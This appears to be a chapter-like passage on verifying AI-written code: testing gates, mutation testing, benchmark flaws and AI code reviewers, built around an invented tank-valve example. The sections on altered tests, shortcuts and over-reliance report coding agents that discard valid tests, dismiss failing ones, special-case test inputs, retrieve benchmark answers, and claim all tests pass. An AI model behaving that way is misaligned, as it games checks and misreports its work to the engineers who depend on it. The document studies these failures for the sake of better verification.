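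Static analysis can only keep problems out of a codebase if its findings can block a change. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written changes it studied. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a common Python checker, and some introduced security findings that nobody visibly discussed. Ignoring a Pylint warning can be sensible, since many concern style. A team could block changes that violate a short list of serious rules and treat other warnings as advice.

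### Example tests and properties

An example test runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected value. It takes minutes to write. A pass shows that the program is right for that input, if the expected value is right. Of the tank's three tests, two match the owner's request and one contradicts it.

A *property-based test* replaces the single expected value with a rule that has to hold for every input. A tool then generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. An engineer could turn the owner's sentence into this property:

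if the level is at least 90%, or sensor A has failed, or sensor B has failed, then the valve is closed

The generated code fails this test almost at once. Suppose the tool picks a level at random between 0% and 100% and makes each sensor fail half the time. Exactly one sensor has failed in half of the inputs, and the level is below 90% in nine-tenths of those, so 45% of inputs expose the defect. Ten inputs would expose it 99.7% of the time. The engineer writes one line and doesn't need to read the code or the generated specification.

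A test generator should produce rare events much more often than they occur in practice. If the tool made each sensor fail in only one input in 1,000, which might be more realistic, 100 inputs would reveal the defect only about 16% of the time.

The property also has a gap, because a program that kept the valve closed forever would satisfy it. The owner presumably wants some water in the tank, but the request doesn't include a condition for when the valve has to open. The team needs to ask for one and add at least one test in which the tank fills.

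### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, it seeds a program with artificial faults, called mutants, and checks whether the tests detect them. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. The usual score is

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant has different code from the original program but always behaves the same way, so no test can kill it. Finding equivalent mutants takes work, and some researchers leave them in when calculating the mutation score. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), for example, divides the number of killed mutants by the total number generated.

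The table covers seven mutants of the tank's generated code, assuming that level readings are whole numbers and that the two sensor-failure tests hold the level at 50%.

| Mutant | Result of the three generated tests |
|---|---|
| Closes above 90%, not at 90% | Killed by the 90% test |
| Closes only if the level is high *and* both sensors have failed | Killed by the 90% test |
| Closes at 90% or if A fails, ignoring B | Killed by the test that fails only A |
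| Closes at 90% or if either sensor fails | Killed by the test that fails only A |
| Closes at 90% or if B fails, ignoring A | Survives |
| Closes at 80% or if both sensors fail | Survives |
| Closes above 89% or if both sensors fail | Equivalent |

The mutation score is 4/(7 − 1), or 67%. Two more tests would raise it to 100%. One would set the level to 89%, the other would fail only sensor B, and both would check that the valve stays open. But the second test would make the suite worse, because two tests would then require the dangerous behaviour. The fourth mutant is the rule the owner asked for, and mutation testing counts rejecting it as a success.

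A mutation score therefore measures how well the tests detect changes to a program's current behavior, which is useful when that behavior is correct. *Coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, has the same limitation, and the tank's three tests probably cover every line of the valve rule. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated strongly with test effectiveness on correct code, but that this strong correlation didn't hold for buggy code. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, similarly treats both measures as more reliable for comparing models on correct code than for finding existing bugs.

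The same caution applies to the most favourable recent result for AI-written tests. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, Leith (2026) compared the tests in a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks with those in Django and Pandas, two mature projects with mainly human-written tests. He undid the code change that accompanied each test and checked whether the test then failed. This happened for 96.6% of Claude's tests, 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas'. When he introduced small artificial faults (mutants) into the changed lines, Claude's tests caught 53% of them, Django's 48% and Pandas' 45%.

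Leith's careful comparison undermines the idea that AI-written tests are always weak. But it uses the finished code as the standard, so a test that enforced a misread requirement would count as effective.

### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

Meta uses mutants to decide which tests to write. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which starts from a written concern such as a past privacy bug. An AI model inserts a similar fault into a piece of code. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

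In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 code classes from its Android apps. ACH made 9,095 mutants (deliberately faulty versions of the code) that compiled and passed the existing tests, and it produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 covered no new lines, so a team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% of the tests they rated for privacy relevance to be relevant. Acceptance varied from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, which may reflect the teams' habits as much as the quality of the tests.

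ACH also made many equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original code. They made up 36% of a hand-checked sample of 381. This wasted computing time but little human time, because the engineers reviewed tests, not mutants. In ordinary mutation testing, someone may have to review the surviving mutants, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) warns that this effort often outweighs the savings from generating mutants efficiently.

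All of ACH's tests pass on the current code, so they can catch future mistakes but not existing defects. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta system, which looks for defects in new changes by generating tests that are meant to fail. A model infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways the change could go wrong. It then writes tests that pass on the previous version and would fail if one of those mistakes occurred. When such a test fails on the actual change, either the change has a bug or its author meant to alter that behaviour.

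Engineers at Meta received a short question about the changed behaviour instead of the test itself. Of 41 such questions, eight led to confirmed bugs, four of them serious. About four in five were false alarms, but dismissing one took a few minutes at most. People had chosen which failures to report, and nobody counted the bugs that the system missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

This method might have caught the tank defect if the plant had an older controller that closed the valve when either sensor failed. The engineer would have received a question such as "The valve used to close when sensor A failed, and now it stays open. Is that expected?" The method doesn't work for a new controller because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

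### Simulation and formal proof

A simulation runs the code against a model of the equipment. Somebody has to build that model and check it against the plant, which takes a lot of work, but the simulation can then test outcomes that matter directly to the owner. A simulated tank could replay the night when sensor B sticks at 70% and sensor A loses power, and the test would fail when the water reached the rim. The expected result is that the tank doesn't overflow, which can be defined without a valve specification.

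The simulation helps only if somebody thinks to test it with a stuck sensor. With both sensors working, the simulated tank would fill to 90% and stop. Passing shows good behaviour only in the situations tried, and only as far as the model resembles the plant.

Formal proof often takes the most effort of any gate. A pass shows that the code meets the specification for every input the specification allows, but not that the specification is right. A proof about the valve rule would also hold only if the controller recognises a failed sensor, so it would not cover the stuck sensor.

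The next table shows how the faulty tank controller fares at each gate. Mutation testing is missing because it judges tests, not code.

| Gate | Expected results from the generated specification | Expected results from the owner's request |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and type checks | Passes | Passes, since the gate uses neither |
| Dependency check | Passes | Passes, since the gate uses neither |
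| Static analysis | Passes | Passes, since the gate uses neither |
| Example tests | Passes | Fails, if a test has one failed sensor and a level below 90% |
| Property-based test | Passes | Fails within a few inputs |
| Simulation | Passes, if the test expects an open valve after one sensor fails | Fails, if the scenario includes the right sensor faults |
| Formal proof | The proof succeeds | The proof fails |

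Spending more on the gates in the middle column would never expose the defect. The property in the right-hand column takes one line.

### Tests from the original need

Expected results should come from the original need, never from the artefact under test. Several experiments support this. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compared test generators given faulty code with a simple baseline given only the original task description. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on small functions and reports that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

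*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same problem in individual tests. When models wrote tests from buggy code, an average of only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many more passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version, like the tank's third test. Reasoning models tended to write more of these tests.

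The rule is necessary but far from enough, because even the higher figure of 25% leaves three-quarters of the faults undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that generating expected results from a written description improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable unless people check them.

Tests written without looking at the code can also reject correct programs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on incorrect ones.

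| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |

The last column is based on only seven to 20 software projects per model, so its figures are very uncertain. The middle column is more reliable, and it means that a failure in an independently generated test suite is weak evidence of a defect. The tank team should respond to such a failure by asking the owner a question, such as "Should the valve close when only sensor A has failed?" If the team tells its coding agent to make every test pass, the agent may break correct code.

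For the valve rule, the owner and an engineer could write two or three properties together. For less important changes, the team could give a test generator the owner's ticket but not the code or the generated specification. Somebody should still compare a few of the tests' expected results with the ticket.

### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Two artefacts based on the same misunderstanding will agree with each other. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a correlated failure and points out that having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't inherit the misunderstanding, for instance by reading the first agent's code. The paper leaves open whether the second agent also needs a different underlying model.

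*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) has some evidence on that question. The researchers had models repair code after a library changed, then used generated tests to decide which repairs to accept. Tests that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote for itself let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for tests from a separate writer. But when the researchers swapped tests among the models, a model's own tests let through 16% of wrong repairs on average, and another model's let through 19%. The skill of the test writer seems to have mattered more than its independence. A better model would still get the tank wrong if it took its expected results from the generated specification.

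Writing the tests before the code doesn't solve the problem either. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent used its own tests to guide its programming. Most of its incorrect solutions passed those tests but failed the project's hidden ones, because the agent wrote both the tests and the code from the same incomplete understanding of the task.

An agent's own passing tests may be very weak evidence that its work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on features that change over several stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the work also passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of cases. That share fell to 24.5% when an earlier stage had failed. In comparisons of the same task and stage, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

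### Weak assertions

An assertion is the line of a test that compares the result with what the author expected. A test without one shows only that the program ran without crashing. For example, a test might simulate a failure of sensor A and run the controller, but never check what the valve does.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files by five coding agents in open-source projects. In 80.2% of them, the added lines had weak assertions or none. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the study looked only at added lines, so a file that already had good assertions could count as having none. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the models in Leith's study existed.

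The classification is also based on an assertion's form rather than its meaning. An assertion that the valve is closed would count as weak because it compares no values, even though it is the right check for the tank. The third generated test could count as strong if it compared the valve's state with the word "open".

Generated tests may have faulty assertions more often than they miss relevant situations. *TestPrism* (2026) sorted 286 failed attempts to generate good tests. In half of them, the tests exercised the relevant behaviour but had faulty assertions. Another 35% missed relevant situations, and the remaining 15% had errors in running the tests.

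An easy way to find weak tests is to run each new test on the old code. A test for a bug fix should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code and found that in most merged fixes, the added tests also passed on the unfixed version. Only about one fix in nine included a test of speed. Speed is unusually hard to test, so tests added with ordinary bug fixes may catch the original problem more often.

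### Altered tests and shortcuts

An agent that controls both the code and the tests can make a failing test pass by changing either one. The agent has to decide which is wrong, and *TDD-Agent* reports cases in which the agent discarded valid tests to accommodate faulty code. In *FeatureArc*, agents usually dismissed their own failing tests. They first checked whether the test had already failed on the starting code in only 23 of 321 such cases.

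A team can prevent some of this by storing the most important tests where the coding agent can't edit them and requiring a person to approve any change to an expected result. Jarmak also proposes tying each verdict to the exact version of the artefact, the checker and the environment. Otherwise, a pass for one version can be mistaken for a pass for another.

Code can also satisfy an unchanged test without doing the task. A program might detect the test's inputs and return the expected answers, or switch off the feature that causes the failure. In benchmarks drawn from public projects, looking up the original programmer's solution is often easier than writing one.

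Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark. Without access to those sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

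The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions this way. Most company pipelines have no published answer to copy, but a similar remedy applies because random inputs and hidden tests are harder for an agent to anticipate than a fixed list it can read.

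### Errors in the test suites

Human-written tests are often wrong too, even in benchmarks that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests taken from the project's own fix. Three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

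In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't include. For example, one project had fixed three faults at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

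These percentages apply to problems that a model often failed, where bad tests were most likely. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because a problem with lenient tests is easy to pass.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers flagged 249. The engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix, a problem they found in 9.4% of the benchmark. The agent-assisted review found it in only 4.1%.

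OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks score, so it has some interest in blaming the tests. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but the audit counted only tasks that a correct solution could fail.

A company's own tests come from much the same process as these benchmarks. Programmers write each test to check one particular change, and they often assume details that they never write down. The tests work reasonably well while the same people maintain the code, but a coding agent has to meet any unwritten assumptions in order to pass.

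### Changes that pass but nobody would merge

Even a fair test suite checks only part of what makes a change acceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the pull requests, and the main analysis used only pull requests that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

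Maintainers disagree among themselves, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. They refused between a half and two-thirds of the AI changes that passed the tests. After adjusting for the 68% acceptance rate on human-written changes, METR estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half.

Some of the refusals were about code quality, such as not following the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Those cases are direct evidence that some tests were too lenient, a flaw that OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark was unlikely to find.

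The models in the study were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models are at least a year old, and the newer ones tended to produce better code. Despite these limits, the result gives a team reason to distinguish code that passes the tests from code that is ready to use when it reports on its pipeline.

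Many developers seem to make that distinction already. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked survey respondents how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI-written change than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. The difference didn't depend measurably on their experience of code review. These are stated intentions, however, and people under time pressure may approve more than they expect to.

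### Over-reliance on test agents

Some AI tools, called test agents, now choose what to test, write and run the tests, and update them when the software changes. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists 12 ways engineers could trust these agents too much.

When an agent designs a test, an engineer may accept its goal, testing technique or expected results without asking whether they are right. The engineer may also misjudge the evidence by believing the agent's claim about what the test demonstrates, its reason for including the test, or a fluent argument linking the two. The engineer may also accept logs and coverage figures that have little to do with the claim, or read a summary of the results without looking at the failures and skipped tests.

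The remaining four arise because the agent keeps working unsupervised. Engineers may assume that a second agent has completed a task handed to it, that regenerated tests are as good as the old ones, that updated tests still serve their original purpose, or that the agent will ask for help when it needs to. For the tank, an agent might "update" a correct test for a single sensor failure to match the generated specification, then report that all tests pass.

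Enoiu's list is conceptual and not based on data. He presents it as a working classification from his own perspective and proposes studies to count how often engineers accept false claims or inspect the evidence. Other research already shows that generated expected results can be wrong and that coverage can mislead, but this doesn't establish how often engineers rely on them without checking. To learn how common habits such as waiting for an agent to ask for help are, a team would have to observe its own engineers.

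## Using AI models as reviewers

A test checks only what someone thought to include. An AI reviewer reads a change and comments on anything that looks wrong, so it might notice that the specification for the invented tank says "both" where the owner wrote "either".

In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey of November 2026, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review their own code. Kerner adds that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags protects against false alarms, but a person who looks only at the flags won't see problems the tool missed.

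### How an AI reviewer works

The most basic AI reviewer receives only the change (the lines added and removed) and an instruction to list any problems. A better-equipped one can also search the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. In the tank project, it could find the existing sensor check with the five-second delay and point out that the new code duplicates it. It would also need the owner's request to catch the word "both".

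Most current reviewers are agents that can open files, search them and run programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models spent 75% of their review steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Running code can settle a question that reading leaves open. In one review, Claude Opus 5 installed the project's build tools and proved that a file was missing from the finished product.

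The agent must then select which findings to report. In this study, the standard instructions were to report only important findings, and the agent ranked them by severity. A team can limit the load on developers by showing them only the first few, since 89% of the bugs the agents found were among their first three comments.

### Detecting bugs in code

CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Each task recreates a past change containing a bug that was later confirmed and fixed. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug got past review and was reported later.

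The agents received the project as it stood at the time, with the title and description of the change, and nobody told them that it contained a bug. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a comment described the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on a sample of 40. The table shows how often an agent identified the bug in its first five comments on the open-source tasks.

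| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed | Average cost per change | Average comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | $2.97 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | $1.76 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | $1.22 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | $1.77 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | $0.62 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | $0.24 | 2.9 |

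The agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and settings. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked rather than on what else it might break. The odds that they detected a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge from elsewhere.

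Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this explained just a fifth of the gap. Another possible reason is that the models' training data included some of the open-source projects' later fixes. It can't have included the private code, so those results are probably a better guide for a company with its own large codebase.

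The agents opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56%. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A model reviewing code for a tank could make the same mistake if the description said "closes the valve on sensor failure" but the code didn't do that.

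CRBugBench provides no false-alarm rate. A comment that doesn't match the known bug may be wrong, or it may describe a different bug that nobody recorded. A developer has to read it either way. If the tank team's 200 weekly changes received comments at Opus 5's rate, developers would have about 1,250 to read each week.

### The case for AI review

The strongest argument for AI review is that Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, without being told that there was anything to find. The paper also compares Opus 5's overall rate of 72% with 50% for people, but that comparison is less useful because the 50% results from the decision to use equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed.

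AI review is also cheap. At Opus 5's average cost, reviewing all 200 of the tank team's weekly changes would cost just under $600, and each review would take about ten minutes of computing time. The model would review the last change on Friday as carefully as the first one on Monday. This matters more as human reviewers cover a smaller share of the output.

AI reviewers are also improving quickly. Between February and July 2026, the detection rate of the best Claude model rose from 48% to 72%. Even a year-old assessment of AI review is likely to be too pessimistic.

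Human reviewers were better than the agents at finding code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it doesn't measure how well AI reviewers find silent defects that are still undiscovered.

### Judging requirements

AI models have so far been less reliable at judging requirements than at finding bugs in code. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 13 requirements for a robotic device for the International Space Station. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, had agreed which requirements broke each of nine quality criteria, including clarity, completeness, necessity and faithfulness to the original need. Each model judged all 13 requirements 100 times.

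In a follow-up, *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested newer models and also gave each model a checklist explaining how experts apply the criteria. The table gives median results for the more recent models. An item is one requirement judged against one criterion.

| Model | Issues found | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% |
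| Claude Opus 5 (follow-up) | 63% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 with checklist | 83% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (follow-up) | 65% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with checklist | 90% | 41% |

In the first study, Opus 4.7 missed two-thirds of the issues, and about half of its flags were wrong. The share of issues it found ranged from 13% to 50% across identical requests. A single clean report from such a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a requirement is sound. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task.

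The word "both" in the tank's specification would break the criterion that a requirement must accurately represent the original need. Opus 4.7 typically missed eight of the nine such issues, even though it had the project description for comparison. It found about half of the issues with ambiguous wording, but it also flagged about a third of the clear requirements as ambiguous.

The checklist helped most where the models were weakest. Without it, Opus 5 also typically missed eight of the nine accuracy issues. It usually found all nine with the checklist, but in a typical run it wrongly flagged one of the four accurate requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged two.

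The follow-up is encouraging, but it tested the checklist under favourable conditions. The experts who produced the answer key also supplied the reasoning behind the checklist, so the result mainly shows that a model can apply one panel's interpretation. The sample of thirteen requirements is also very small. Small differences between the two studies' results mean little because the follow-up dropped one of the first study's categories.

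### What a flag is worth

Most of an AI reviewer's flags can be wrong even if its error rates sound reasonable. Suppose the tank team's reviewer flags half of the defective changes and 20% of the clean ones, similar to some rates in the requirements study. The table shows the result for one week.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clean changes | 36 | 144 | 180 |
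| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Only 10 of the 46 flags (22%) are right. Clean changes outnumber defective ones by nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. A developer who sees this many wrong flags may start to dismiss them all.

The absence of a flag lowers the chance that a change is defective only from 10% to 6.5%. Under the cost formula used earlier for the tank team, the best checking time would fall from about 12 minutes to 10 for an unflagged change and rise to 16 for a flagged one. The team would save less than three of its 41 hours a week. This estimate assumes that a flag is just a warning, and a comment that names the faulty line would save more time.

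Reducing the false-alarm rate to 5% would leave 19 flags, 10 of them correct. Raising the detection rate to 75% instead would produce 51 flags, 15 of them correct, and cut the number of unflagged defects from ten to five. The first improvement would suit a team whose developers are ignoring flags, while the second matters more if nobody reads the unflagged changes.

Longer instructions don't reliably reduce false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code when they judge it against requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. An expert checklist reduced false alarms for Opus 5 but increased them for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a team would have to test any prompt with the model it uses.

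### AI reviews given to developers

Combining human and AI reviews should catch more defects than either alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all professionals. They put 48 issues into 12 small programs, then compared reviews that developers wrote from scratch with reviews that started from a list of GPT-4's comments.

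Reviews by developers who started from GPT-4's comments covered a median of 50% of the issues, the same as reviews by developers working alone. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the issues on average, so the combined reviews would have covered roughly 70% if developers had still found half of the issues independently.

The AI comments seem to have replaced part of the developers' own search. Developers kept most of the comments they received and concentrated on the lines those comments mentioned. Their reviews were longer and reported more issues, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of GPT-4's additional issues at 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 3, and that of the planted issues at 2.2. One severe bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

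In one study, each developer did three code reviews, each under a different condition. In the third condition, the developer started from comments that identified every planted issue and supposedly came from an AI tool. These reviews usually reported all of the planted issues, but they took about as long as the other two kinds because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Starting from the comments also didn't make the developers more confident.

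GPT-4 is far weaker than current AI reviewers, so a team using Opus 5 would probably find more severe bugs than these developers did. But the effect on attention may persist, because a developer who starts from a better list has even more reason to trust it and stop there. Tufano and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments, so that it doesn't affect their first search.

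### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own work may repeat the reasoning that produced the error. Suppose the model in the tank example wrote "both" because many manuals in its training data describe systems that keep running while one of two sensors still works. A second copy of the model was trained on the same manuals and may accept "both" for the same reason. A different company's model was probably trained on many of them too. The two checks would then tend to miss the same defects (*correlated misses*), so the second would catch fewer additional defects than its own detection rate suggests.

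Measurements outside code review show that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that models' errors may become more alike as models improve.

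*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This figure may not apply to code review, because predicting events is very different from finding a fault in code, where the evidence is in front of the reviewer.

The closest evidence on code review comes from Yang and colleagues, who had an agent combine three independent reviews into one. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the bugs within its first five comments. Combining three reviews by that model raised the figure to 61%, while combining reviews by three different models raised it to 60%. Using different models brought no extra benefit, even though one of the three came from another company. These results don't directly measure whether the models miss the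 same bugs, because the combining agent might have discarded some correct findings.

A second review by the same model can produce new findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of only 52.2% between the findings of reviews by one model. A team that gets new findings after adding a second model should therefore compare them with the findings from a second run of the first model before attributing them to the change of model. Some of the new findings may also be false alarms.

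The evidence for starting a new conversation is better. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they can correct when the same errors come from somebody else. On average, they left 64.5% of such errors uncorrected. The tests mainly involved mathematics and used models from 2025 or earlier, but it takes the team little effort to give the artefact to a new session that has no record of writing it.

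Giving the reviewer different information may help more than using a different model. For example, even the model that wrote the tank's specification might catch the word "both" if it is given the owner's ticket.

### Trust in other tools

Many pipelines also give the AI reviewer the results of static analysis. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied what happens when those results are wrong. They asked models to judge C and C++ functions with known security faults, along with the repaired versions. Some of the accompanying analysis notes were true, while others wrongly indicated that a missing check was present or that an existing check was missing.

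False alarms did little harm. The models often looked at the line in question, found the check and dismissed the warning. False assurances were more dangerous. The share of faulty functions that one model, deepseek-chat, detected fell from 75% with true notes to 64% with false assurances, and the detection rate of two other models fell by 19 percentage points. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

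The model could check the assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During a normal review, an assurance seems to have led the model to skip that check.

Liu and Gao tried eight countermeasures. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's detection of faulty functions that came with false assurances. They tested the countermeasures on different sets of functions, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful.

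| Countermeasure | Change in detection rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18, but only +8 on new functions |
| Remove the assurances | No effect |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
| Verify each claim in a separate request and withhold those refuted | +6 |
| Verify each claim separately and list those refuted | +13, and +12 on new functions |
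| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | +5 |
| Ask for a verdict first, then show the verified notes and list those refuted | +6 |

Verifying the claims separately and listing the refuted ones was the only countermeasure with a convincing gain on new functions. On a second model, qwen-plus, the 6-point gain was not statistically significant. The rewording looked like the best option in the first trial but failed when the researchers repeated the trial, so a team should be wary of any prompt tested only on the examples used to choose it.

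The model could disprove each of Liu and Gao's invented notes by reading a single function, but mistakes by real tools can be harder to disprove. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, so static analysis results may add less to an AI review than teams expect. Passed tests could act as a similar assurance, though the study didn't examine this.

### Settings that the evidence favours

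An AI reviewer should receive the original request, the repository and a short checklist from people who know the domain. Large changes are harder to review, so splitting them by purpose should help both AI and human reviewers. If the pipeline passes on assurances from other tools, a separate request should first check them against the code.

The review should take place in a new conversation. Teams should choose a model mainly by how well it detects defects in their own past changes, because general rankings and release dates are unreliable guides. A model from a different company is a reasonable choice if it performs as well, but the evidence for preferring one is weak.

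More computing effort can help, though the returns vary. GPT-5.6 Luna found 36% of bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, but the highest setting cost 23 times as much. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of ranked findings raised its detection rate by about 5 points at similar cost, which was better value than combining several reviews. The same request barely improved Opus 5's first five comments and increased its output to about ten comments per change.

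If an AI reviewer may edit code as well as comment on it, the team also has to measure the errors its edits introduce. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts both the programs that a reviewer corrects and those that it breaks.

Yang and colleagues support merging changes without human review only for narrow, low-consequence work. For more serious work, a human reviewer should write down their own findings before reading the AI's. For the tank's valve rule, an engineer would first compare the ticket with the specification and list the differences. A new AI session would then list every difference between the same two documents, and the engineer would check that list against their own.

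## Why human reviewers accept faulty output

In the invented tank example, someone skims the faulty specification, and a reviewer later approves the code. Lack of time may explain both lapses. But people who supervise machines also miss errors when they have time to look, and psychologists were studying why decades before AI models wrote code.

### Findings from cockpits and visual search

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job can make the remaining human part harder. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, using skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge based her argument on industrial control rooms and earlier research, and did not run an experiment.

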